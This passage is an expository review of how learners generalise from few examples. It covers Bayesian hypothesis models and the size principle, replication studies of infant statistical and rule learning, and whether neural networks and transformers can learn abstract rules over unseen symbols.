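The sum runs over all the hypotheses h′. P(X | h) is the likelihood, the chance of getting these examples if h is correct. If someone draws the examples at random from a set with |h| members, each has a chance of 1/|h|, and n of them together have a chance of 1/|h|ⁿ. A hypothesis that leaves out any of the examples has a likelihood of zero. Among hypotheses that contain all the examples, smaller sets therefore have higher likelihoods, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of examples, which is known as the size principle. To judge whether a new item belongs, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it.

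Tenenbaum's 1999 paper *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* tested these ideas with a game. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule, and the player sees a few accepted numbers drawn at random. Suppose they are 16, 8, 2 and 64, which are all even and all powers of two. There are 50 even numbers, so the chance of drawing these four from them is 1 in 50⁴, or 1 in 6.25 million. There are six powers of two, counting from 2, so the chance of drawing the four from those is 1 in 6⁴, or 1 in 1,296. The examples are therefore (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times as likely if the rule is "powers of two" as if it is "even numbers". After 16 alone, the ratio would be only about 8 to 1.

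The same reasoning applies to words. Jenkins et al. (2015) describe a proposal by Xu and Tenenbaum that children notice "suspicious coincidences" when they learn a name such as "fep". If "fep" meant any dog, and one dog in ten were a Labrador, three randomly chosen feps would all be Labradors only one time in a thousand. So a child who hears three Labradors called "feps" has good reason to think the word means "Labrador".

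However, the size principle also favours absurd hypotheses. "Powers of two except 32" has only five members and contains all four examples, so its likelihood is higher than that of "powers of two" by a factor of (6/5)⁴, or about two. Likelihood alone would always favour the set that contains exactly the numbers seen so far, and only the prior can prevent this. The table shows the probabilities after 16, 8, 2 and 64 for a learner that considers three rules. In the middle column, the rules were equally probable at the start. In the last column, "powers of two except 32" had a prior of one in a thousand, and the other two rules shared the rest equally.

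| Rule | Equal priors | Low prior for the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Powers of two | 32.5% | 99.6% |
| Powers of two except 32 | 67.5% | 0.4% |

A learner can still detect a real exception despite giving it a low prior. If the learner saw 40 random examples and the number 32 was never among them, the likelihood would favour the exception by (6/5)⁴⁰, or about 1,470 to 1, enough to outweigh the prior of about 500 to 1 against it.

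Tenenbaum asked eight people to rate the probability that each of 30 test numbers belonged with the examples. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 a little higher than 9, and 17 a little higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they gave ratings close to one for powers of two and close to zero for other numbers. A third set of examples, 16, 23, 19 and 20, suggested no simple mathematical rule. The ratings then fell with distance from the examples, dropping below one half about two or three numbers beyond the smallest and largest.

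### Are rules and similarity one process?

Psychologists have often treated following a rule and judging similarity as separate processes. Tenenbaum argues that the same calculation produces both. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the evidence for "powers of two" is so much stronger than for "even numbers" that its predictions dominate, and the learner appears to follow a rule. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, the leading hypotheses are ranges of similar size. "16 to 23" has eight members and "15 to 24" has ten, so the examples are only (10/8)⁴, or 2.4, times as likely under the smaller range. Many overlapping ranges therefore keep some probability. The farther a number is from the examples, the fewer of these ranges include it, so confidence fades gradually, much as in Shepard's theory.

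Tenenbaum tested the size principle and the averaging over hypotheses by removing each from the model in turn. Without the size principle, the model matched people's ratings after one example, but its generalisations did not narrow after four. Without averaging, it always used the smallest hypothesis that fitted the examples. This worked for the powers of two but was too restrictive in the other cases. After examples ranging from 16 to 23, for instance, it would rule out 24 entirely. The full model accounted for 91 percent of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74 percent without the size principle and 47 percent without averaging.

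Eight people is a small sample, and the model had two adjustable settings. But the results were similar in another experiment, in which people learned made-up words from photographs of objects. After seeing one toy dalmatian, they extended the word to other objects based on similarity, but after seeing three dalmatians, they mostly limited it to dalmatians. The full model accounted for 98 percent of the variation in this experiment.

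The theory also differs from some older models of similarity in the predicted effect of adding examples. In a model that stores examples and adds up a new item's similarity to each, another example can only raise the total, whereas under the size principle it can lower a number's chances. Suppose every example falls between 16 and 23, and we want to know whether 26 belongs too. Four examples favour "16 to 23" over "16 to 26" by 3.6 to 1, while eight favour it by 13 to 1. In *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) describe leading models of categorisation and generalisation as qualitatively different. If Tenenbaum is right about a single process, that process cannot be the summing of similarities that many models assume.

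Poth accepts that the Bayesian calculation unifies different patterns of generalisation. One of these patterns is a problem for any theory that treats similarity as distance. The psychologist Amos Tversky observed that people find Tel Aviv more similar to New York than New York to Tel Aviv, although distance is the same in both directions. Bayesian generalisation can be stronger in one direction than the other. Suppose "even numbers" and "powers of two" are the only hypotheses and start out equally probable. A learner that sees the program accept 10 can be certain that it also accepts 16, because only "even numbers" contains 10. A learner that sees it accept 16 gives "even numbers" a probability of 11 percent, and therefore gives the same probability to the program accepting 10.

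But Poth argues that the calculation doesn't remove the need for similarity. Shepard defined similarity by distance and Tversky by shared and distinct features, and the Bayesian formula is compatible with both definitions because it assumes neither. However, the formula uses the sizes of sets, and a learner often can't count a set's members. Nobody knows, for example, how many mushrooms there have been or ever will be. To judge that "edible mushroom" is narrower than "mushroom", a learner may have to consider how varied each kind is, which is a judgement of similarity. On Poth's view, the Bayesian account specifies the problem the learner solves, but an account of similarity is still needed to explain how the learner represents the things it compares.

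Tenenbaum's own methods support this criticism. He modelled his hypotheses for the number game on an analysis of how similar people find the numbers from 0 to 9. For the word experiment, he derived them from the participants' ratings of how similar the objects were. He also suggested that the brain might approximate the full calculation using separate circuits for rules and similarity. There is a good case for one underlying calculation, but people's sense of similarity helped determine the hypotheses it used.

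### Who supplies the hypotheses?

Tenenbaum gave his model 5,083 hypotheses, of which 5,050 were ranges of consecutive numbers and 33 were mathematical sets, such as square numbers and multiples of small numbers. The model could find "powers of two" because he had included it. With the ranges alone, the smallest hypothesis containing 16, 8, 2 and 64 would have been "2 to 64", and the model would have accepted 33 as readily as 32. A fair objection is that the modeller did the difficult part by supplying the hypotheses, and the model only had to choose among them.

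Some of this is unavoidable, since every learner needs a bias. But a modeller doesn't have to write out every hypothesis. A learner can build its own from parts such as "power of", "multiple of" and "except", and lower a hypothesis's prior for each extra part. If each part made a hypothesis 30 times less probable, "powers of two except 32", which adds the parts "except" and "32", would start 900 times less probable than "powers of two". The priors also depend on the vocabulary. Goodman's speakers of "grue" and "bleen" would need more parts to express "green" than "grue".

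A learner can also take part of its prior from experience with other problems. Russell's 1986 paper *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction* illustrates this with a traveller who meets her first Italian. She hears him speak Italian and concludes that all Italians speak it, but when she learns that his name is Giuseppe, she does not conclude that all Italians share it. In each case she has one example and no counterexamples, so the difference must come from what she knows about other groups. People within a country mostly share a language, but almost every social group uses a variety of names.

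Russell expressed the regularity about languages as a logical rule, which he called a determination. For any people x and y, any country w and any language z:

if x and y both have nationality w, and y speaks z, then x speaks z.

The determination mentions neither Italy nor Italian. But if y is Giuseppe, w is Italy and z is Italian, it follows by deduction that every Italian speaks Italian. The uncertainty is now whether nationality determines language, which the traveller could have checked on French or Japanese people before she left home. Russell insists on such outside evidence because a determination adds support to a rule only if it has also held in cases that the rule does not cover.

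Some generalisations need more than one example. Diamonds come in several colours, so the type of a jewel does not determine its colour, and a single green emerald is weak evidence about the colour of other emeralds. But there may be a weaker rule that if many stones of one type all have the same colour, then all stones of that type do. Sapphires and rubies support this rule, and diamonds don't contradict it, because a large group of diamonds would probably include several colours.

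Russell also uses this regularity against "grue". Someone could define a colour like grue whose definition switches in 1872. Every emerald examined before 1872 would have fitted it, but the green ones examined later would not. Predictions based on such colours have failed whenever the date has passed, which counts against a colour whose date is still to come. This improves on Goodman's appeal to entrenchment because it depends on which predictions came true, not only on which words people used. But Russell accepts that the higher regularities also need support, and that at some level a learner must simply generalise from repeated cases.

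A strict determination also fails on a country such as Switzerland, which has several national languages. In 2007, Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum published a probabilistic version of learning at two levels, using Goodman's example of bags of marbles. In a simple case, a learner considers two possibilities equally likely. Either each bag contains a single colour, black or white with equal chances, or every bag is an even mixture of the two. The learner draws five marbles from each of three large bags, and the five from each bag are all the same colour.

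If each bag has a single colour, this result was certain. If the bags are mixed, the chance that five marbles from one bag match is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16, and the chance that this happens in all three bags is 1 in 4,096. If the learner now draws one black marble from a fourth bag, it can be more than 99.9 percent sure that the next marble from that bag will be black. Without the earlier bags, it could have been only 75 percent sure. If the earlier bags had been mixed, its confidence would have been 50 percent, the same as before it drew the black marble.

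The learner learned something about bags in general from the earlier marbles, which made a single marble informative about a new bag. None of the earlier marbles came from the fourth bag, and none of them needed to be black. The 2007 model replaces the two possibilities with a continuous scale of how uniform bags tend to be, and it learns where bags in general fall on that scale at the same time as it learns what each bag contains.

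Neural networks can acquire this kind of higher-level knowledge too. Shepard and Kannappan built a small network with 20 inputs for a series of stimuli, such as tones of rising pitch. Each internal unit responded to a range of neighbouring stimuli, and these ranges varied in size, as Shepard's regions do. After the network was trained on one stimulus, its response to the others fell off exponentially. The researchers then taught it ten different responses, one after another, all to the same five neighbouring stimuli. When they taught it a new response to just one of the five, that response dropped more sharply at the edges of the group, which showed that earlier tasks had changed how far the network generalised from a single example.

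In later work, researchers train a network to behave as if it had a chosen prior. They draw a rule at random from the prior, give the network a few examples of the rule, and test it on others. They then adjust the network's starting settings so that it would have learned the rule better, and repeat this with thousands of other rules. On average over rules drawn from the prior, no learner can predict better than one that applies Bayes' theorem with that prior, so the training pushes the network towards that learner's predictions.

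In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025), McCoy and Griffiths used artificial languages to give a neural network a Bayesian prior. The network could then learn new formal patterns from a little data, as a Bayesian model can. It also learned aspects of English syntax from naturally occurring sentences, which explicit Bayesian models struggle to handle. This is good evidence that learning from few examples doesn't require a written list of hypotheses. It does less to explain where the prior comes from, because the researchers chose the distribution of languages used in training.

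### How the examples were chosen

A learner with the right abstraction among its hypotheses and a sensible prior can still go wrong if it misjudges how the examples were chosen. The size principle assumes strong sampling, in which examples are drawn at random from the set that the rule defines. Suppose instead that the player of the number game picks 16, 8, 2 and 64 herself, and the program accepts each one. This is called weak sampling, because her choice of examples does not depend on the rule. The program would accept all four numbers under either "even numbers" or "powers of two", so both hypotheses have a likelihood of 1, and "powers of two" loses its advantage of 4,800 to 1. To tell the two apart, the player should try 10 next, which is even but not a power of two.

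People take some account of how examples were sampled. Fernbach's *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* found that people followed the size principle more often when the experiment made strong sampling explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified. But they did not follow it consistently, so a model that always assumes strong sampling will not describe everyone.

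Similarity judgements provide broader but less direct evidence. If the size principle applies to them, a feature that few objects share should matter more than one that many share. Having trunks, for example, should make two animals seem more alike than having legs does. Peterson and Griffiths used people's similarity ratings to estimate how much weight each feature had. The average correlation between a feature's weight and the number of objects that had it, both on logarithmic scales, was −0.43 across 15 categories from one database and −0.63 across 17 other data sets. The correlation was also negative for each of five sets of photographs.

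The correlation was negative in 36 of the 37 data sets, but its strength varied widely, and Peterson and Griffiths could not explain why. The pattern also does not prove that people assume random draws, because Navarro and Perfors showed in 2010 that it can also arise in learners who prefer features whose members closely resemble one another.

A mistaken assumption about sampling can make a false rule look almost certain. Suppose one swan in ten worldwide were black. A hundred swans drawn at random would all be white only about once in 38,000 tries, so someone who had seen a hundred white swans might rule out black swans being that common. But if that person had never left Europe, every swan they saw would have come from a region without wild black swans, and the last ninety-nine would have added almost no information about swans in Australia.

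## Do infants learn rules or only track statistics?

The adults who played the number game already knew what powers of two were. Infants have had far less time to acquire abstractions, so psychologists study them to learn how early people can learn an abstract rule. Infants also learn without labelled examples. Aslin and Saffran (2025) note that children pick up the speech sounds of their native language by 12 months just by listening.

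In the 1990s, two sets of experiments seemed to show that infants under nine months old could track statistics and learn rules. Later work has weakened the evidence for both abilities, especially for rules.

### Finding words in a stream of syllables

Fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words. An infant who hears "prettybaby" has to discover that "pretty" is a word and "tyba" is not. One clue is that the syllables inside a word keep following each other, while many different syllables can follow the end of a word. The transitional probability from syllable X to syllable Y measures this:

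transitional probability = (times Y follows X) / (times X occurs).

Suppose a language has four words, "pabiku", "tibudo", "golatu" and "daropi", and an infant hears "pabikutibudopabikugolatupabikudaropi".

| Pair | Times the first syllable occurs | Times the pair occurs | Transitional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| pa–bi | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| bi–ku | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| ku–ti | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| ku–go | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
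| do–pa | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A learner that puts a word boundary wherever the probability drops will correctly cut the stream after every "ku". It will miss the boundary between "tibudo" and "pabiku", because "do" occurs only once, so only one syllable follows it. With more speech, other syllables would follow "do", and the learner would find this boundary too.

Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport tested whether infants can use this clue in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants* (1996). They played 24 infants two minutes of four made-up words in random order. A speech synthesiser produced the stream in a monotone without pauses, so only the transitional probabilities showed where one word ended and the next began. These were 1 within words and about 0.33 between them.

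The researchers then measured how long each infant listened to test items. A light flashed on one side of the infant, and a loudspeaker repeated an item for as long as the infant looked towards the light, up to 15 seconds. On average, infants listened for 7.97 seconds to the words and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in orders that had never occurred. Infants often listen longer to unfamiliar items in such experiments, and the difference showed that these infants could tell the two kinds of item apart.

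A second group of 24 infants had a harder test, using the four words in the table's example. The unfamiliar items were now "part-words" such as "pigola", which combines the end of "daropi" with the start of "golatu". Infants had heard "pigola" whenever "golatu" followed "daropi", but the transition from "pi" to "go" had a low probability. They listened to part-words for 7.60 seconds and to words for 6.77 seconds. Each part-word had occurred only about a third as often as a word, so infants might have told the two apart by counting whole sequences. A follow-up, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, found that they used transitional probability instead.

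### Patterns in new syllables

A learner that has only tracked transitions between syllables cannot use them to judge syllables it has never heard. In 1999, Gary Marcus and three colleagues used this to test whether seven-month-olds could learn a rule. Each infant heard two minutes of three-syllable "sentences" that all followed one pattern, either ABA, as in "ga ti ga" and "li na li", or ABB, as in "ga ti ti" and "li na na". The test sentences used only new syllables. Half followed ABA, such as "wo fe wo", and half followed ABB, such as "wo fe fe".

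No infant had heard "wo" or "fe" during training, so the transitions in the training sentences gave no basis for distinguishing "wo fe wo" from "wo fe fe". The two are also the same length. They differ in which positions hold the same syllable, and sameness is an abstraction that applies to any syllables. Infants listened longer to sentences with the pattern they had not heard in training.

The infants could also have been responding to a pattern of voicing. Some consonants, such as "g" and "w", are voiced, meaning that the vocal cords vibrate, while others, such as "t" and "f", are not. Some ABA training sentences, such as "ga ti ga", had the order voiced, unvoiced, voiced, and so did the test sentence "wo fe wo". An infant could have recognised that order without noticing the repeated syllable. Marcus and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every training consonant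 was voiced, so that training contained no information about the order of voiced and unvoiced sounds.

ABB contains an immediate repetition and ABA does not, so infants might have learned only whether a syllable came twice in a row. To test for this simpler rule, the researchers replaced ABA with AAB in the third experiment. Both patterns now contained an immediate repetition, so infants had to know something about where the repetition came to tell the patterns apart.

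*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of the same question, gives the effect sizes for the three experiments. Each effect size is the difference between two average looking times, divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how much looking times vary) and corrected slightly for small samples.

| Patterns | Infants who looked longer for the new pattern | Average time, familiar and new pattern | Effect size |
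|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 15 of 16 | 6.3 s and 9.0 s | 1.13 |
| ABA and ABB, voicing controlled | 15 of 16 | 5.6 s and 7.35 s | 0.76 |
| AAB and ABB | 16 of 16 | 6.4 s and 8.5 s | 1.19 |

Marcus and his colleagues acknowledged that an infant who attended only to the last two syllables could tell AAB from ABB, because only ABB ends with a repetition. But "the last two syllables are the same" is still a rule about sameness, and it applies to syllables the infant has never heard. The researchers concluded that infants have one mechanism for tracking statistics and another for learning rules over variables, and argued that a popular type of neural network could not learn such rules.

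### Repeating the rule experiment

Dozens of studies followed, using syllables, tones, shapes, faces and gestures. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams, 2018) pooled 63 experiments on 1,318 infants. Across 95 separate results, the average effect size was 0.25 (95 percent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.40). This is much smaller than the original effects, and the individual results varied far more than chance would explain.

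On average, infants learned better from speech than from other stimuli, but this advantage seemed to extend to anything meaningful to them, such as pictures of dogs or tones they had first encountered as communication.

Rabagliati and colleagues also checked whether journals' preference for positive results could have produced the whole effect. If infants had learned nothing and only chance positives were published, p-values just below the usual cut-off of 0.05 would be as common as much smaller ones. Among the 36 significant results, the smaller ones were clearly more common. This is good evidence that some of the experiments detected a real effect, but it does not correct the average for unpublished failures.

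One such failure appeared only in a footnote. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the psychologist LouAnn Gerken tested seven-month-olds on the AAB and ABB patterns in a pilot study and could not reproduce the original result. She then tested nine-month-olds with only four training sentences. They generalised when the sentences used different syllables throughout, but not when every B syllable was "di", as in "le di le" and "wi di wi". Those sentences also fit the narrower rule "a syllable, then 'di', then the first syllable again", which a learner following the size principle should favour.

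Geambașu and colleagues repeated the experiment that controlled for voicing as closely as they could, using the original recordings and procedure with 96 seven-month-olds in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked for an average of 6.60 seconds when they heard the new pattern and 6.52 seconds for the familiar one. The 95 percent interval for this difference ran from −0.69 to 0.84 seconds, which excludes the 1.75 seconds that Marcus and his colleagues found, but not a small effect. The average effect of 0.25 from the earlier studies would amount to only about 0.6 seconds, given how much the Dutch infants' looking times varied.

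The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how likely the data are under two hypotheses. The data were about three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would end up about 75 percent sure there was no effect.

ManyBabies 3 had a much better chance of detecting a small effect. Thirty laboratories tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months, from 16 countries. The analysis included 650 of them, after exclusions for reasons such as equipment errors and fussiness. A journal had accepted the design and analysis plan before data collection began. In simulations with only 400 infants, the planned analysis detected an effect size of 0.1 about 93 percent of the time.

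The infants heard either ABA or ABB sentences for two minutes, then both patterns in new syllables, such as "lo ni lo" and "lo ni ni". They showed no preference. Average looking time was longer for the new pattern in seven of the twelve test trials and for the familiar pattern in the other five. Across all trials, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2 percent less looking for the new pattern to 3 percent more. In the original experiment with voicing controlled, infants had looked 31 percent longer for the new pattern. By the rough conversion from the Dutch data, even an effect size of 0.25 would mean looking about 9 percent longer.

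Visser and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 30 in favour of no effect, which they call strong evidence. However, their calculation treated every possible effect size as equally plausible beforehand, including unrealistically large ones, which tends to favour "no effect". The narrow confidence interval does not depend on this assumption, so it is more convincing.

Only one of the 31 samples (one laboratory contributed two) showed a significant effect, and it contained 15 infants. Chance alone should produce one or two false positives among 31 samples. Age, exposure to several languages and the method of measuring looking made no detectable difference. One laboratory accidentally played the training sentences for four minutes instead of two, and its infants showed no significant effect either.

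### Explaining the null result

Changes to the sounds might have made the rule harder to learn. Marcus and his colleagues used synthesised English-like syllables of varying length and intonation. ManyBabies 3 used natural syllables made from sounds common to many languages, and matched them in pitch, loudness and duration. This matching could have removed a helpful cue, but Visser and colleagues point out that other researchers had reported rule learning with similarly matched syllables. Visser and colleagues also made the A and B syllables in each sentence differ in both consonant and vowel, which should have made the pattern easier to notice.

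The Dutch study used the original sounds and still found no effect. Its infants might have struggled because the sounds were English, but that would not explain the result of ManyBabies 3, which chose sounds to suit all its participants. Neither study tested a large group of English-learning seven-month-olds with the original recordings. ManyBabies 3 tested only 19 English-learning infants of that age with the original head-turning method, and they showed no effect with the new sounds. Even if such infants did learn from the original recordings, success with only one set of sounds would be weak evidence that they had learned a rule about sameness, because such a rule should work for any syllables that infants can tell apart.

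Looking time may also be a poor measure of what infants know. An infant who has learned a pattern may prefer something new, or may still prefer the familiar pattern while getting used to it. *What's in a looking time preference?* uses the 1999 experiments to show how hard it is to predict which an infant will prefer. Infants in those experiments preferred the new pattern, although earlier research might have suggested they would prefer the familiar pattern in new sounds. If half the infants in ManyBabies 3 had preferred the new pattern and half the familiar one, the average difference could have been zero even though all of them had learned.

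The study cannot fully exclude this, because the researchers had to remove the part of their statistical model that allowed infants to differ in how they responded to the two patterns in order to get the calculation to work. However, researchers generally expect older infants to shift towards novelty, and ManyBabies 3 found no change with age. The first ManyBabies project used the same kinds of measurement and found that infants prefer speech directed at infants to speech directed at adults. Looking time can therefore reveal a preference across many laboratories, though that project did not require infants to learn anything during the experiment.

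Gemignani, de la Cruz-Pavía and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of infant fNIRS studies*, combined 23 brain-imaging studies that used light to measure changes in blood oxygen in the brains of 487 infants, from newborns to nine-month-olds. Sequences with repetitions produced the strongest responses, with an average effect size of 0.27 in the left temporal region, an area important for speech. Eleven of the studies were unpublished, which reduces the worry that failed experiments were left out, though all eleven came from one researcher's laboratory.

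Most of these studies compared a pattern such as ABB with ABC, which has no repetition. They suggest that very young infants notice when neighbouring syllables are the same. Marcus claimed more than this, since the infants in his study had to learn one pattern and then distinguish it from another in new syllables. Teams from ManyBabies 3 are now looking for rule learning with brain imaging and pupil measurements.

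The remaining explanation is that infants of this age do not learn such rules from two minutes of speech. This seems the most likely reading of ManyBabies 3, but it does not explain the original results. If infants had no preference, at least 15 of 16 would look longer for the new pattern in only about one in 3,900 experiments, yet Marcus and his colleagues found this three times. Chance in the selection of infants is therefore not a plausible explanation on its own. The sounds, the participants or the procedure may have mattered. Rabagliati and colleagues also warn that infant researchers often have to make subjective decisions about data, such as whether to exclude a fussy baby.

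Visser and colleagues conclude that infants' ability to show rule learning is not robust and at least depends on context. Individual positive findings are now weaker evidence of rule learning, including the report in *Very young infants learn abstract rules in the visual modality* (Ferguson, Franconeri and Waxman, 2018) that three-month-olds can learn patterns of shapes laid out in space.

The logic of the original test still holds despite the null result, because learned transitions could not explain success with new syllables. Children do eventually generalise the grammar of their language to new words, so when they learn rules remains an open question. Nor is the null result evidence that infants track statistics instead, because an infant who had learned every transition in the training sentences would have treated the two test patterns alike, and so would an infant who had learned nothing.

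### How well has statistical learning replicated?

Aslin (2017) writes in *Statistical learning* that the 1996 experiments led to "dozens of confirmations" in different senses, subjects and species. But a count of successes does not show how large or reliable an effect is. In *Quantifying Infants' Statistical Word Segmentation*, Black and Bergmann (2017) calculated effect sizes of 0.40 and 0.38 for the original experiments, then combined 68 results from 20 papers, with 1,454 infants.

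Seventeen of the results came from experiments similar enough to the original to count as replications. Their average effect size was 0.21, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.40. Across all 68 results, the average effect size was 0.09, and the confidence interval included zero. This larger set is harder to interpret because in 16 of the experiments another cue, such as stress, conflicted with the transitional probabilities. However, effects were not reliably weaker in those experiments.

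| | Tracking transitions | Learning repetition rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original effect sizes | 0.40 and 0.38 | 1.13, 0.76 and 1.19 |
| Average across later work | 0.21 in replications, 0.09 overall | 0.25 |
| Test in dozens of laboratories | None known | No effect |

The average for repetition rules includes the original experiments. On the combined evidence from smaller studies, statistical learning was no better established than rule learning. The main difference is that researchers have since run a large test of rule learning with a plan fixed in advance, and they do not seem to have run one for statistical word segmentation in infants. Black and Bergmann's collection has grown to 103 experiments in a later version, *Statistical word segmentation*, but more small studies do not replace such a test.

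The typical experiment in Black and Bergmann's collection had 22 infants. An experiment that small would find a significant result only 42 percent of the time if the effect size were the original one, and only 16 percent of the time if it were 0.21. A failed replication with so few infants is therefore weak evidence against statistical learning, and a successful one is likely to exaggerate the effect. Still, the significant results across the whole collection included more very small p-values than selective publication alone would produce, as Rabagliati and colleagues had also found for rule learning.

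Among the replications, the average effect size was 0.32 with synthetic speech but only 0.02 with natural speech. Black and Bergmann suggest that natural speech is more complex, so infants may still prefer familiar sequences when the test begins. A similar explanation might make the ManyBabies 3 results compatible with rule learning, but in both cases researchers would need a way to predict which infants will prefer familiar sequences and which will prefer new ones. Black and Bergmann warn that counting a preference in either direction as success, without predicting the direction, increases the risk of false positives. They found no shift in preference with age.

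Evidence from adults is also less secure than the fame of the finding suggests. FORRT's *Word Segmentation*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat an early experiment with adults. It records the attempt as a failure, with weak and mixed evidence that people had found the words.

There is better evidence that the statistics are available to infants than that infants use them to find words. Johnson and Tyler (2010) cite an analysis of Dutch and English speech to infants, which concluded that syllable patterns could help them locate word boundaries. But infants in the original experiments heard only three-syllable words, and Black and Bergmann note that the effect has failed to replicate when word lengths varied. Real languages mix short and long words, so the experiments are some evidence that infants can track transitions between syllables in simplified speech,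 but much weaker evidence that they find words this way at home.

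## How does a neural network come to hold a rule instead of a list of cases?

Marcus and his colleagues claimed that a popular type of neural network cannot learn rules about sameness. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) describes the test behind this claim, which does not depend on how infants behave. Marcus and his colleagues trained a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a copy of its previous internal activity as a memory, to predict the next syllable in sentences such as "ga ti ga". The network learned the training sentences but predicted badly when sentences used new syllables.

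### Why a new syllable is out of reach

The difficulty appears even in a network that only has to repeat its input. Suppose it has one input unit and one output unit for each syllable. When it receives "ga", the "ga" input has the value 1 and every other input has the value 0. After each example, standard training changes the weight from input i to output j by

change = η × x_i × e_j,

where η is a small constant, x_i is the value of the input, and e_j is how far the output fell short of the right value. Training on "ga", "li" and "ni" builds a strong connection from each of these inputs to its own output. But the "wo" input is 0 in every example, so the weights leading out of it keep their random starting values. The right value for the "wo" output is also 0 in every example, so training teaches that output to stay off. The network ends up with three separate facts, and nothing in it amounts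 to "repeat the input".

Encoding the syllables differently might help, though more examples with the same syllables would not. If each syllable is encoded as a list of phonetic features, a new syllable may consist of features that already appeared in training. Alhama and Zuidema illustrate Marcus's view of this with three training items, [1, 1, 1], [1, 0, 0] and [1, 0, 1]. On this view, the network can generalise to [1, 1, 0], because each feature had the required value in at least one training item, but not to [0, 1, 0], because the first feature was never 0.

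### Replies to Marcus

Alhama and Zuidema review about a dozen models that other researchers built in response. Some changed how the syllables were encoded. Negishi represented each syllable by two continuous numbers, one for vowel height and one for where in the mouth the speaker forms the sound, and the network then made larger errors on the unfamiliar pattern. Marcus objected that a unit which can take any value, connected to an output with a weight of 1, already works like a variable in algebra. Alhama and Zuidema are not convinced, because the network's internal layer distorts the number before it reaches the output.

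Seidenberg and Elman first trained their network on 120 syllables to report whether each one matched the one before, and then on labelled sentences of both patterns, ABA and ABB. The network clearly distinguished the patterns when tested with new syllables. Its output was 0.004 and 0.008 for two ABA sentences, and 0.853 and 0.622 for two ABB sentences. But the infants had heard only one pattern, and nobody had told them when two syllables matched.

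Altmann and Dienes let their network keep learning during the test but froze some of its weights to preserve what it had learned in training. Its predictions were closer to the right syllable for the familiar pattern. Marcus pointed out that the syllable it predicted most strongly sometimes fit one pattern and sometimes the other.

Dominey and Ramus provide the most informative comparison because they tried two versions of a network. Only the second behaved like the infants, and it had a memory for the last five syllables and a component that checked whether the current syllable matched any of them. Two other models in the review also had a built-in way to detect repetition. Most of the successful models therefore depended on something the modeller had supplied, often the comparison that the rule requires.

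Alhama and Zuidema add that most of the researchers measured only whether a network responded differently to the two patterns. Few checked whether it had learned the rule, for example by testing whether it would complete "wo fe" with "wo".

### Copying from context

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, proved that Marcus was right about fully connected networks, a large class in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Suppose such a network learns to label pairs of letters as "same" or "different", but never sees C or D in training. It has separate input units for "C in second place" and "D in second place". Both units are 0 throughout training, so swapping them would not change how training runs. The network therefore has no basis for treating CC differently from CD, apart from its random starting weights.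 The proof holds however many training examples the network receives.

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, compare their inputs with one another. Each attention head in a transformer has three tables of weights, and it multiplies every token's vector by each of them to produce a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at one position with the key at each position available to it, and gives a larger share of attention to better matches. For two positions with match scores of 4 and 1, the shares would be 95 and 5 percent. The head's output at the query's position is the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

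Two copies of the same token start with the same vector, so an attention head can detect that they match without learning anything about that particular token. It can also copy a token's value to a later position. For example, an "induction head" finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came next. If "Rossi" followed "Giuseppe" earlier in a text, the head raises the probability of "Rossi" when "Giuseppe" appears again.

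Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide transformer can learn to classify strings by the relations between their symbols, including symbols it has never seen. With n training examples and a risk δ that the guarantee fails, the error is at most about

C√(ln(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ),

where C is a constant that depends on the task, and ρ measures the variety of the symbols. If short computer programs each use two variable names, drawn evenly from a hundred, any given name appears in one program in 50, and ρ is 50. With 400 names, ρ is 200 and the second term halves. No number of extra programs can reduce that term if they all use the same few names. The proof concerns transformers with a single layer in which only the final weights are trained, but larger transformers in their experiments also improved on unseen names as the training set grew.

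Producing an unseen symbol is harder than classifying one. Boix-Adserà and colleagues showed that large transformers fail at the simplest such task, which is to copy the symbol they are given. Training on A and B changes the weights along the directions of the vectors that represent A and B. Random vectors with hundreds of numbers are almost at right angles to each other, so these changes barely affect how the network handles a new symbol D. This is a version of Marcus's problem in a modern network. Adding one trainable number to each attention head, which lets the head pass vectors through unchanged, solved the problem. Adding two such numbers per head, 288 in all, also slightly improved the predictions of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on Wikipedia text.

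### A rule inside a language model

A language model's training data usually contains every token many times, but the model still has to apply patterns to combinations that were not in the data. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested Llama3-70B, a 2024 model, on the two patterns from the first infant experiment. Each prompt contained two complete examples and one incomplete one, all made of randomly chosen tokens. A prompt for ABA might be "cup fish cup, road lamp road, tin moon", and the right answer would be "tin". The model answered 95 percent of the prompts correctly.

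An ordinary induction head cannot help here because "moon" has not appeared earlier in the prompt. Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three stages.

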